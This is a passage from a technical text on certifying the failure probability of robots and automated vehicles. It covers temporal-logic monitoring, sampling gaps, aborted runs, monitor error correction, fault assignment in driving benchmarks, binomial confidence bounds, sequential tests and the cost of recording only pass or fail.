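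The operator can combine the last two ideas by collecting a small set of trajectories before writing the formula and labelling each one acceptable or unacceptable by hand. For the pedestrian rule, the set should include a parked car, a run with no pedestrian, a car that drives on while a pedestrian crosses in two seconds, and a car that stops in time but too far along the road. A computer then evaluates the formula on each trajectory. If a result differs from the label, either the formula or the label is wrong. Both misbracketed formulas above would fail this test on the pedestrian who crosses in two seconds. The method finds only mistakes for which someone has thought of a trajectory. Drawn examples also did not help Hurley and colleagues' participants, which is a reason not to expect too much from examples that reviewers invent themselves.

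## Turning a recorded run into a verdict

A program called a monitor applies the finished formula to a recorded trajectory and returns one bit, pass or fail. The logic is simple enough to work through by hand, but even a correct monitor can return the wrong verdict if the recording has gaps, stops early or contains errors.

### Filling in the table

*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (Koll, Rosulek and Abbas, 2026) describes a monitoring algorithm that fills in a table with one row per time stamp and one column per part of the formula. It works from the last time stamp back to the first, and within each row from the single comparisons to the whole formula, so each cell depends only on cells that are already filled in. The paper's tables hold margins, but the same method works with true and false values.

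Take a short version of the pedestrian rule, in which $p$ is 1 while a pedestrian is on the road and $v$ is the car's speed:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,3]}\bigl((p\ge 1)\to\mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}(v\le 0.1)\bigr).$$

| Time (s) | $p$ | $v$ (m/s) | $v\le 0.1$ | Standstill within 3 s | "If ... then" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | false | false | true |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | false | true | true |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | false | true | true |
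| 3 | 1 | 4 | false | true | true |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | true | – | – |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | true | – | – |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | false | – | – |

For the row at 3 seconds, the monitor checks the samples from 3 to 6 seconds and records "true" because there is a standstill at 4 seconds. For the row at 0 seconds, it records "false" because there is no standstill up to 3 seconds. The "if ... then" is still true in that row because there is no pedestrian yet. All four entries in the last column are true, so the run is safe. If the pedestrian had already been on the road at 0 seconds, the same drive would have been unsafe.

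### What happens between samples

This verdict is based on only seven instants. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025) note in *RTAMT* that the discrete-time rules evaluate a formula only at the sampled instants, so a monitor can miss a violation between two of them. A vehicle moving at 20 m/s and logged at 10 Hz (ten samples a second) travels 2 m between samples.

Suppose a small drone must stay 0.5 m away from a lamp post but flies past it at 0.4 m, travelling 2 m between samples. If the nearest samples fall 1 m before and 1 m after the closest point, the logged distance is $\sqrt{1^2+0.4^2}\approx 1.08$ m both times, and the monitor returns "safe". The drone is too close for only 0.6 m of its path, so if the samples are randomly timed relative to the flyby, the log has a 30% chance of recording the violation. Interpolating the drone's position and then computing the distance along that path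 reveals the violation, provided that the drone flew straight. Interpolating between the two logged distances doesn't, because both are 1.08 m.

Simulators can miss collisions in the same way. *Efficient n-to-n Collision Detection for Space Debris using 4D AABB Trees* (2019) uses the term "tunneling" for objects passing through each other between time steps. *Continuous Collision Detection for a Robotic Arm* (2019) compared a step-by-step check with a continuous check, which covers the whole motion, on 1,000 random straight paths. The step-by-step check missed collisions even with shorter steps. The continuous check cannot miss a collision, but it can raise false alarms.

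An evaluator who has only the samples can require extra distance at each of them. Fainekos and Pappas build on this idea for a relative of STL in *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications*. In their approach, a pass on the samples carries over to the continuous signal if the signal's dynamics meet certain conditions and the samples pass by a large enough margin. The drone's distance from the post cannot change faster than 20 m/s. Between two samples 0.1 seconds apart, the distance can therefore fall at most 1 m below the lower sample, since it also has to rise again. If every sample is at least 1.5 m, the drone never came closer than 0.5 m. A drone that stayed 1.2 m away would fail this test too, so failing it means only that the log is inconclusive. Sampling at 100 Hz reduces the extra distance from 1 m to 0.1 m.

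If a gap in the recording is so long that no sample falls inside a time window, the algorithm Koll and colleagues describe treats "eventually" as violated and "always" as satisfied. A rule such as "always keep 0.5 m away" therefore passes in any window without data, so the evaluator has to look for gaps before running the monitor.

### Runs that end too early

The formula determines how long a recording must be. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule. A comparison requires no future data, "not" adds nothing, and "and" requires as much as whichever of its two parts requires more. A temporal operator with window $[a,b]$ adds $b$ to whatever its contents require. The formula in the table has a horizon of $3+3=6$ seconds, meaning it requires that much future data.

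*Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) handles recordings that end before the formula's time window does by considering every way the signals could continue. The run is already safe if every continuation satisfies the formula, and already unsafe if every continuation violates it. Otherwise the monitor can return a third verdict, "unknown", as in *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023). Deshmukh and colleagues also compute an interval that contains every margin the finished run could have. Suppose the corridor robot, which must stay 0.5 m from people for 60 seconds, has come no closer than 0.7 m when the recording stops at 40 seconds. At best its final margin is 0.2 m, and at worst it touches someone and the margin is −0.5 m. The interval from −0.5 to 0.2 m includes both passing and failing margins, so the verdict is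 "unknown". If the robot had already come as close as 0.4 m to someone, the upper end would be −0.1 m and the verdict would be "unsafe".

A run fails an "always" rule at the first violation, and otherwise passes only when the run ends. It meets a deadline as soon as the required event happens, and otherwise misses it only when the deadline expires. Deshmukh and colleagues stopped simulations as soon as the verdict was certain, which cut simulation time by 10% to 20% in most of their experiments.

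Some tools return only pass or fail. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (Waga, 2020) describes one that passes an unfinished run if some continuation could still satisfy the formula. This rule suits a search for failures, because any run it rejects would violate the formula however it continued. It is a bad rule for estimating a failure probability, because a run whose recording stops after one second would usually pass, even if the robot failed later.

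### Crashed and aborted runs

An evaluator who wants a rate has to decide how to treat the unknown runs. For example, out of 1,000 runs, 975 might be safe, 5 might be unsafe, and 20 might abort before a verdict because the simulator crashes or somebody stops the vehicle.

| Treatment of the 20 runs | Reported rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 5/980 = 0.51% | Too low if dangerous runs abort more often |
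| Count them as unsafe | 25/1,000 = 2.5% | Too high if most would have ended safely |
| Replace them with newly drawn runs | About 0.51% | Same bias as dropping them |
| Repeat them with the same conditions | Between 0.5% and 2.5% | They may abort again |

If crashed runs are dropped or replaced with newly drawn ones, the final sample contains only conditions under which a run can finish. Repeating a crashed run with the same starting conditions and disturbances avoids this if something like a full disk caused the crash. But if the simulator's physics breaks down whenever two bodies touch, the repeat will crash too, and the sample will be missing the collisions.

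The number of unsafe runs in this sample lies between 5 and 25, whatever the aborted runs would have shown. With a tolerance of 5%, the evaluator could count all the aborted runs as unsafe without changing the verdict. With a tolerance of 1%, the verdict depends on them, so someone has to find out why they stopped.

On a real road, a person or a safety monitor usually intervenes because the situation looks dangerous, so these aborted runs are far from a random sample. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary. The evaluator has to use the data logged before the braking to reconstruct what would have happened without it, perhaps including how other road users would have reacted. The answer depends on the model used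 for the reconstruction, and Salako and Muhammad leave the resulting uncertainty out of their calculations.

### Judging a machine by its own sensors

Outside simulation, the log often comes from the machine's own sensors, so a sensor error affects both the control and the verdict. Suppose the corridor robot's distance sensor reads 0.2 m too high. The controller keeps the reading at 0.5 m, so the robot passes people at 0.3 m. The monitor uses the same reading and returns "safe". A separate scanner on the wall would expose the error, but more runs with the same sensor wouldn't.

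The separate scanner has errors too. If the size of these errors has a known limit, the monitor can replace each reading with an interval, as in *Online Monitoring of Spatio-Temporal Properties for Imprecise Signals* (2021). With an error of at most 0.1 m, the true value is certainly above the 0.5 m threshold when the reading is 0.65 m and below it when the reading is 0.35 m, but it could be on either side when the reading is 0.55 m.

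### How wrong verdicts distort the rate

In the braking example, the car hits the pedestrian in 0.135% of runs. Suppose the monitor misses 10% of these contacts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the safe runs. In 100,000 runs, it would flag about 121 of the 135 contacts and about 499 of the 99,865 safe runs. The measured contact rate would be 0.62%, more than four times the true rate, and about four out of five flags would be false.

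With $p$ now the failure probability, let $s$ be the share of unsafe runs that the monitor flags and $f$ the share of safe runs that it flags. The reported rate is

$$q=s\,p+f\,(1-p),$$

and solving for $p$ gives

$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies it for language models that grade other models' answers. The same algebra applies here and gives a true rate of $(0.00621-0.005)/(0.9-0.005)\approx 0.00135$.

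The correction depends on both $s$ and $f$, but for rare failures $f$ matters far more. If the evaluator assumes that $s$ is 80% instead of 90%, the corrected rate becomes 0.15%, which is still close. If she assumes that $f$ is 0.4%, the corrected rate is 0.25%, and if she assumes 0.6%, it is 0.02%. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which corrects the output of a classifier that searches police crash reports, describes the same situation, where uncertainty about false alarms outweighs everything else. Measuring $f$ to within a standard error of 0.05 percentage points would take about 20,000 safe runs with independently checked verdicts.

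Such small false-alarm rates are also easy to exceed. *FlashDrive* (2026), which tests driving software in the simulator AlpaSim, counts a run as positive if an event occurs at any point, and warns that the off-road flag can be noisy near intersections. A 60-second run logged at 10 Hz has 600 samples. If each has an independent one-in-100,000 chance of a false flag, the monitor wrongly flags about 0.6% of safe runs.

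Even with the right $s$ and $f$, the correction can give a negative failure probability. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that this happens when the reported rate is below the false-alarm rate. In 1,000 runs of the braking car, the evaluator expects about six flags but has roughly a one-in-four chance of seeing fewer than five, which would make the estimate negative. The correction also cannot recover missed failures when a monitor flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge of AI agents that handle transactions reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23.

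Another mistake is to correct one system's results with error rates measured on a different system. Suppose a second car has the same true contact rate as the first but passes closer to people, so the monitor wrongly flags 0.7% of its safe runs. Correcting with the first car's error rates gives 0.36% for the second car, which makes it look more than twice as dangerous as the first. Fiedler found a case with language models in which using shared error rates made the worse model look better, and the interval indicated high confidence in that wrong ranking.

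It often takes less work to have people review every flagged run. If the reviewers are right, this removes the false alarms and leaves a rate of $s\,p$, or 0.12% here. They also have to review a random sample of unflagged runs to learn about the misses. The evaluator should record false alarms and misses separately, because Salako and Muhammad found that logs without this distinction can lead to dangerously optimistic reliability claims, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

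### Whose fault was the collision?

Driving benchmarks often count only "at-fault" collisions. If another driver runs into the back of a car waiting at a red light, few people would call the waiting car's software unsafe. Sensors can't measure fault, so these benchmarks use geometry to decide which collisions count.

According to *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), the nuPlan benchmark counts a collision as at fault if the planner should have been able to prevent it, as when the vehicle drives into a stopped object. Under the scoring described in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), an at-fault collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian multiplies the run's score by 0, and one with a single object such as a traffic cone multiplies it by 0.5. An evaluator who needs a pass/fail verdict has to decide whether a run with the 0.5 multiplier passes.

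*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) adapts nuPlan's rules for assigning fault in collisions for the BehaviorBench benchmark. A test car moving slower than 0.1 m/s is not at fault. Otherwise, it is at fault if it hits something stationary, or if it closes at more than 0.5 m/s on a road user within a 60-degree cone ahead. For contact from the side or behind, it is at fault only during a lane change, defined as overlapping at least two lanes on the map and drifting sideways by more than 0.3 m. The car is at fault for any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist.

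Other evaluations use simpler rules. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026), which also uses AlpaSim, counts front and side collisions as at fault, while *FlashDrive* counts every collision. The same crash can therefore get different verdicts:

| Collision | *FlashDrive* | *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* | *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test car drives into a stopped car | Counts | Counts | Counts |
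| Another car swerves into its side while it keeps its lane | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
| It brakes hard for no reason and a car hits it from behind | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| A cyclist rides into the back of the moving test car | Counts | Does not count | Counts |

The third row is the most troubling because the car that caused the crash gets no blame when fault is judged by geometry. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* gives a reason to take such cases seriously, since its cautious driving policy collided slightly more often than its normal one. The researchers attribute this to hesitation that provokes unsafe interactions.

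The rule for ending a run also affects which collisions are counted. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* stops evaluating a scene at the first collision of any type. If another car hits the test car from behind early on, anything the test car would have hit later is not counted.

An operator can reduce bias in assigning fault by setting the fault rule before the runs begin and publishing the rate of all collisions next to the at-fault rate, as *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) does. If the gap between the two rates is large, a reviewer knows to watch the recordings of collisions that were not counted as at-fault.

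## From verdicts to a certified failure probability

The evaluator has $n$ verdicts from the monitor, $k$ of them unsafe, and wants an upper limit on the failure probability $p$. If the runs are independent and the system stays the same throughout, $k$ follows a binomial distribution with parameters $n$ and $p$.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose all $n$ runs were safe. A system with failure probability $p$ produces such a record with probability $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. If $p$ is above the tolerance $\varepsilon$, the probability is below $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The evaluator therefore chooses $n$ so that

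$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\le\delta,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)},$$

where $1-\delta$ is the confidence. If she issues a certificate only when all $n$ runs are safe, a system that is worse than the tolerance has a chance of less than $\delta$ of getting one.

For a tolerance of 1% at 95% confidence, she needs 299 runs, because $0.99^{298}\approx 0.05004$ is slightly above 0.05 and $0.99^{299}\approx 0.0495$ is below it. For 0.1% she needs 2,995. Since $1-\varepsilon\le e^{-\varepsilon}$, it is always enough to do $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ runs, which is about $3/\varepsilon$ at 95% confidence. *Energy-preserving Bayesian model reduction* (2026) uses this simpler formula to certify the stability of simplified physical models, with about 3,000 samples for 0.1%.

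The same arithmetic makes very small tolerances impractical. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, calculate that certifying one failure in a billion takes about three billion failure-free executions. At one minute per run, a single simulator would need about 5,700 years. They propose proving part of the claim instead of testing all of it. If a proof rules out failures for all but one in a thousand inputs, the evaluator needs to sample only the remaining inputs, and about three million executions are enough. Their tool does this for programs that compute with integers, which are very different from a neural network that steers a car.

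The zero-failure rule also rejects many good systems. The braking car from the first section fails in 0.135% of runs, far below a tolerance of 1%, yet it has about a one-in-three chance of at least one failure in 299 runs. An evaluator can make the test more forgiving by allowing one failure and making more runs. She then needs

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n+n\,\varepsilon\,(1-\varepsilon)^{n-1}\le\delta,$$

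which gives 473 runs for 1% at 95%.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed (1% at 95%) | Chance that the braking car passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 67% |
| 1 | 473 | 87% |
| 2 | 628 | 95% |

In all three tests, a car with a failure probability of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing. The extra runs only reduce the risk of rejecting a good car.

### The Clopper–Pearson limit

An evaluator who has already made her runs can ask which failure probabilities are compatible with the result. The usual answer goes back to Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*. The upper limit $U_k$ after $k$ failures is the failure probability at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly $\delta$:

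$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,U_k^{\,j}\,(1-U_k)^{n-j}=\delta .$$

Software computes the solution as the $1-\delta$ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$. If every run failed, the limit is 1. With no failures, the equation reduces to the zero-failure rule, $U_0=1-\delta^{1/n}$. For 299 runs, the 95% limit is 0.997% with no failures and 1.58% with one.

The limit is valid for every $n$ and every $p$. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves this for the corresponding lower limit on a success rate, and the same argument works for an upper limit. A count of $k$ or fewer failures becomes less likely as the failure probability rises, so $U_k$ is below the true $p$ exactly when a count of $k$ or fewer has a probability of less than $\delta$ at that $p$. Let $k^*$ be the largest count for which this holds. The limit is wrong only if the evaluator sees $k^*$ or fewer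 failures, which has a probability of less than $\delta$. If there is no such count, the limit is never wrong.

The real error rate is often well below $\delta$, because the failure count is a whole number. With 299 runs and a true failure probability of 1.5%, the limit is wrong only when no run fails, which happens about 1.1% of the time. If the true probability is 0.9%, the limit is never wrong, since the lowest limit that 299 runs can give is 0.997%.

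Statisticians disagree about whether this caution is worthwhile. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that some regulators require exact intervals like Clopper and Pearson's, because their coverage never falls below the stated level, but that using them has drawbacks. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals for small samples, though their coverage can fall below the stated level for some values of $p$. A one-sided Wilson limit, for example, would certify a failure probability of at most 1% at a nominal 95% confidence after 268 runs without a failure, and a car that fails in exactly 1% of runs would pass that test 6.8% of the time. That may be acceptable in an opinion poll, but it is harder to defend in a safety certificate, which is supposed to guarantee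 a maximum error rate.

### Why the normal approximation fails near zero

Many textbooks instead add a multiple of the standard error to the observed rate $\hat p=k/n$:

$$\hat p+1.645\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}.$$

This is the one-sided 95% version of the Wald interval, which treats the observed rate as normally distributed. After zero failures, $\hat p$ and its standard error are both zero, so the upper limit is zero, even after a single run. After one failure in 299 runs, the upper limit is 0.88%, compared with 1.58% from the Clopper-Pearson interval. An evaluator with a tolerance of 1% would therefore certify a car after zero or one failure in 299 runs. A car that fails in exactly 1% of runs would be certified about 20% of the time, four times the nominal 5% error rate.

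Brown and colleagues found that the Wald interval's coverage is erratic far more often than people realise, and that common textbook rules about when it is safe to use are unreliable. This matters for robots because hardware tests are expensive. *AnyRank* (2026) observes that robotics papers typically use methods that are valid only for large samples, although hardware budgets are often too small to collect them.

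### Stopping early

The Clopper–Pearson limit assumes that the evaluator fixed $n$ in advance. Suppose she plans 299 runs, sees one failure, and extends the test to 473 runs because the table allows one failure there. A car that fails in exactly 1% of runs then gets a second chance to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5.0% to 7.6%. A further extension to 628 runs raises it to over 9%. If she kept extending the test and checking the limit, the car would eventually pass.

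A sequential test allows for this repeated checking. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who bets on the verdicts, a construction that Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use to decide whether a newly trained controller may replace the current one. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets before each run that it will be safe, at odds that would be fair if $p$ were exactly $\varepsilon$. For pass/fail verdicts, the evaluator picks a number $p_1$ below $\varepsilon$. She multiplies the capital by $(1-p_1)/(1-\varepsilon)$ after a safe run and by $p_1/\varepsilon$ after an unsafe one. If $p=\varepsilon$, the expected factor is

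$$\varepsilon\cdot\frac{p_1}{\varepsilon}+(1-\varepsilon)\cdot\frac{1-p_1}{1-\varepsilon}=1,$$

and if $p$ is higher, the expected factor is below 1. So the gambler cannot expect to make money on a system that is worse than the tolerance. A theorem called Ville's inequality turns this into a guarantee. If capital starts at 1, never becomes negative and has no expected growth, the probability that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. At 95% confidence, the evaluator can check the capital after every run and issue the certificate as soon as it reaches 20.

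With $p_1=0$, the gambler bets everything on there being no failures. The capital reaches 20 after 299 safe runs, and a single failure reduces it to zero, so this is the zero-failure rule. With $p_1=0.1\%$, passing without a failure takes 332 runs instead of 299, but each failure adds only about 255 runs. The braking car would pass after about 505 runs on average, and it would always pass if the evaluator could continue for long enough.

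Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s uses the same ratio and adds a lower limit at which the evaluator rejects the system. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) replaces the fixed $p_1$ with an average computed from the earlier runs, so the bet adapts to the system. The bet on a run must not depend on that run's result. After each run, the values of $p$ that such tests have not yet rejected give an interval. These intervals form a *confidence sequence*, which means that they all contain the true $p$ at once with the stated confidence. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on checking explanations of how neural networks work, gives a simpler construction. It divides the permitted error among all possible sample sizes, giving size $n$ a share proportional to $1/n^2$.

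Sequential testing can take significantly fewer runs than testing in fixed batches, as *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found when comparing pairs of robot controllers on pass/fail results.

### What the certificate means

A complete certificate for the braking car might read: "For runs drawn from scenario distribution D and judged by specification S, software version V has a failure probability of at most 1%, at 95% confidence."

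The bound applies to the failure probability $p$, which is an average over the scenario distribution, so a car that fails every time on black ice can still have a failure probability below 1% if ice occurs in only 0.5% of the scenarios. Because $p$ is a probability per run, converting it to failures per hour or per kilometre requires knowing how many runs occur in an hour or a kilometre. At the certified limit of 1%, the expected number of unsafe runs in 10,000 is 100.

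The 95% describes the method's reliability over repeated samples, not the probability that this particular car's failure rate is below 1%. Clopper and Pearson define the confidence coefficient as the percentage of repeated samples in which the statement about the proportion is correct. Suppose a developer submits 100 different cars for the 299-run test and each fails in just over 1% of runs. About five will pass, and their certificates will all be false. Calculating the probability that a certified car meets the tolerance also requires knowing how common bad cars are among those submitted.

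### How the assumptions fail

The runs have to be independent. Suppose an evaluator makes 300 runs on ten randomly chosen road layouts, 30 on each, and the layout alone determines whether the car fails. She then has only ten independent trials. If the car never fails, the upper limit on its failure probability is 26%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent runs would give. Simulators can also make runs dependent by reusing random numbers or carrying over part of their state from one run to the next.

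The system must also stay unchanged during the test. If a developer repairs a fault after run 200, the earlier runs were made with different software, and the count has to start again. Even with a fresh count for each version, the chance of a false pass grows with repeated attempts. If a developer submits 20 versions in turn, each with a failure probability just over 1%, there is about a 64% chance that at least one passes the 299-run test. Tangri and Calliess avoid this by dividing one error budget among an unlimited series of tests. In the simplest form, the first test gets half the budget, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and the shares of the infinite series add up to the whole budget. Applied to the zero-failure rule with a total budget of 5%, this gives 368, 477 and 546 runs for the first three versions. They also freeze each new controller during its test and forbid the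 developer from using the test data to train or choose it. Their own method bounds expected cumulative cost rather than failure probability.

The operator has to fix the specification before anyone sees the results, since otherwise she could choose a threshold that no run happened to violate. The monitor's errors also affect the certified limit. If it misses 10% of unsafe runs, a certified upper limit of 1% on the probability of a recorded failure implies a limit of about 1.1% on the probability of a real one.

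The hardest condition to meet is that test scenarios have the same distribution as scenarios in use. Suppose a car fails in 5% of runs on wet roads and 0.1% on dry roads. If 10% of the test runs are on wet roads, its failure probability is 0.59%, and it can receive a 1% certificate. In a rainy season with 40% wet roads, its failure probability is 2.06%. More test runs with the old mixture would only measure the 0.59% more precisely. Ray and Thakkar state the same condition explicitly for software and say that if the input distribution is an estimate, the guarantee has to include that estimate's uncertainty.

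Recordings from the real environment offer one way to avoid relying on an inaccurate simulator. Tangri and Calliess take trajectories of the current, safe controller and weight them by how much more or less likely the new controller would have been to choose the same actions. Their guarantee does not depend on the simulator's quality. The method needs controllers that choose actions at random with known probabilities, and the current controller must sometimes do what the new one would do.

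### Certifying a sealed controller in simulation

*CORE-RL*, by GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), is the closest of three recent examples to the procedure described here. They consider a company that buys a controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) and cannot look inside it. They trained controllers with four algorithms for each of three simulated robots, then tested the whole loop in simulation with 10,000 runs per setting, a tolerance of 5% and a confidence of 90%. To keep the runs independent, they reset the simulator and drew a new starting state and new noise for each run.

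A run counted as a failure if the robot did not complete its task or if its accumulated safety cost exceeded a budget of 100. Without added noise, only two of the twelve controllers passed, both trained with an algorithm called TRPO-Lagrangian, which penalises safety costs during training. Its results for the three robots were:

| Robot | Task not completed | Over safety budget | Either | Upper limit | Result |
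|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.81% | 0% | 0.81% | 1.04% | Pass |
| Car | 1.64% | 3.00% | 4.60% | 5.10% | Fail |
| Point | 0.80% | 2.09% | 2.87% | 3.28% | Pass |

The car controller failed the evaluation although its observed failure rate was below 5%. GS and colleagues had divided the permitted 10% error among nine noise settings so that all nine limits would hold at once. A 90% limit for this setting alone would have been about 4.9%, low enough to pass. The certified figure limits the probability that a run is unsafe or leaves the task unfinished. On the safety condition alone, the car controller would have passed, as would five of the twelve controllers. For the ant robot, every recorded failure was an unfinished task.

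The noise tests show how much the failure rate depends on the scenario distribution. Gaussian noise scaled to 10% of the point robot's action range left the failure rate at 2.96%, but noise at only 5% of the range of its sensor readings raised it to 38.9%. Neither result has yet been checked on a physical robot, and GS and colleagues list testing in a real deployment as future work.

They also give a table of the minimum number of runs needed to certify a failure probability of at most 5% with 90% confidence: 45 if no runs fail and 77 if one does. They suggest saving effort by adding runs only while certification still looks feasible, but the table's numbers assume that the number of runs is fixed in advance. If an evaluator extends a 45-run test to 77 after one failure, a controller that fails in exactly 5% of runs passes 14.5% of the time, above the permitted 10%. A sequential test would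 keep that rate within the limit.

### An authority sets the limit for emergency braking

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority first set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which it must hold. The developer then has to show that the system stays within that limit. This division of labour is useful because it forces the authority to state the tolerance publicly before testing starts. Levy and Perl argue that engineering alone cannot determine that number.

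Their example is an emergency-braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion hours of operation, a figure borrowed from aviation. They divide this limit among glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. The developer takes images in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian, disturbs them at random and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer. The developer checks that these scores follow a normal distribution, or transforms them until they do, then uses the fitted curve to estimate the chance of a misclassification. Averaging this estimate over the images and adding an error margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages, gives an upper limit on that chance.

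The procedure tests only the vision network and does not simulate a braking car, so it cannot show whether a misclassified image would lead to a collision. It also starts from images that the network classifies correctly, so it leaves out mistakes on undisturbed images. Finally, it compares a probability per disturbed image with a limit per hour, although a car that processes ten images a second processes 36,000 an hour.

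The example is a walk-through with no measured failure rate, so nobody has certified a braking system this way yet. The proposed limit would also be very hard to reach. Even if the estimated failure rate were zero, Hoeffding's inequality would require about $2.3\times10^{18}$ images to bring the margin down to one in a billion at 99% confidence. The zero-failure rule would need about 4.6 billion runs. The fitted normal curve does not solve this problem. In the comparison that Levy and Perl cite, its estimates were within 1% of exact values for small aircraft-collision networks, which is too coarse to give much support for using it at one in a billion.

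### No events in twenty components

Observing no failures can still leave a high upper limit on the failure rate when there are few independent units. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) tested how often its evaluation method would report a fault in a component that had none, using a simulated decision-making system with 24 components under three levels of demand. The method made no such false report in 20 components, which gives a 95% upper limit of $1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 13.9\%$ on the false-report rate. This was below the 20% tolerance that Zhu and Chang had fixed beforehand, so the method passed.

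The main experiment included 3,456,000 simulated episodes, but Zhu and Chang did not count them as independent because many tested the same component. Counting each combination of component and demand level separately would give 54 units and a limit of 5.4%, which they report only descriptively. The other four components are missing because the system used them too rarely to provide enough evidence. This gap is specific to closed-loop testing, where the system's behaviour determines which components get tested.

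The simulation covers the whole loop, but the 13.9% is a limit on the evaluation method's false alarms. It does not bound the system's failure probability or the share of real faults that the method misses.

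## The statistical cost of recording only pass or fail

The Clopper–Pearson limit uses only the number of runs and the number of failures. Suppose one car stops about 4 m short of the pedestrian in each of 299 runs, and another stops 1 cm short every time. Both get the same certificate, a failure probability of at most 1% at 95% confidence. Most engineers would want to know about the second car's 1 cm margin, because slightly worn brakes could turn every one of its runs into a collision. The evaluator measured the distances but discarded them by recording only pass or fail.

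### An old argument in medicine

Statisticians call reducing a measurement to two categories *dichotomising*. They have argued about it mostly in medicine, where researchers turn blood pressure into "hypertensive" or "not hypertensive". Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, report that splitting a variable at its median reduces a study's power, its chance of detecting a real relationship, by the same amount as discarding a third of the data. They add that dichotomising treats people just either side of the cut as very different, although they are nearly the same. The braking car passes whether it stops 4 m short or 1 cm short, but fails if it overshoots by 1 cm.

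Clinical trials often record only a yes/no outcome. The blog post *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (Erik, 2026), whose title quotes the statistician Stephen Senn, summarises a study of 21,435 randomised trials that Erik wrote with Senn and Frank Harrell. Two thirds of the trials had a yes/no outcome. These trials had more participants on average than those with a numerical outcome, but also larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. The comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from reducing numerical measurements to yes or no, since some outcomes, such as death, have only two values.

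In *Disappointing dichotomies*, Senn (2003) criticises sorting patients into those who "responded" to a treatment and those who did not, but accepts that "cured" and "not cured" may be the only meaningful categories in a trial of a drug against infection. Hitting a pedestrian is a natural category in the same way, but the distances can still help to estimate how often the car will hit someone. A commenter on Erik's post makes a similar point about decisions, noting that a track coach either selects a runner or doesn't, but still times her in seconds.

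A drug trial usually tests whether a treatment shifts an average, whereas a safety test estimates how often the margin falls below zero. A pass/fail verdict records whether the margin fell below zero, so the information lost by using only verdicts has to be worked out for estimating that frequency rather than an average.

### Deriving the loss

Suppose the stopping margin $M$ is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a run is unsafe if $M$ is below a threshold $c$. The standardised threshold

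$$z=\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}$$

is the threshold's position relative to the mean, in standard deviations. The failure probability is $p=\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Its density is $\varphi$. For the braking car, with a mean of 3 m and a standard deviation of 1 m, $z=-3$.

Assume for now that the evaluator knows $\sigma$ and needs to estimate only $\mu$. If she keeps the measurements from $n$ runs, she can estimate $\mu$ by their average, which has variance $\sigma^2/n$.

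If she keeps only the verdicts, she has the observed failure rate $\hat p$, which has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. She can still work back to $\mu$, because each value of $\mu$ implies a different failure probability. A small change in $\mu$ changes $p$ by $\varphi(z)/\sigma$ times as much, in the opposite direction. An error in $\hat p$ therefore becomes an error in $\mu$ that is $\sigma/\varphi(z)$ times as large, and the variance of her estimate is approximately

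$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{\Phi(z)\,(1-\Phi(z))}{\varphi(z)^2}.$$

Dividing the first variance by the second gives the share of the information that the verdict keeps:

$$\frac{\varphi(z)^2}{\Phi(z)\,(1-\Phi(z))}.$$

"Information" here means Fisher information, which is inversely proportional to the variance of a good estimate in a large sample. A share of 50% means an evaluator with only verdicts needs twice as many runs for the same precision.

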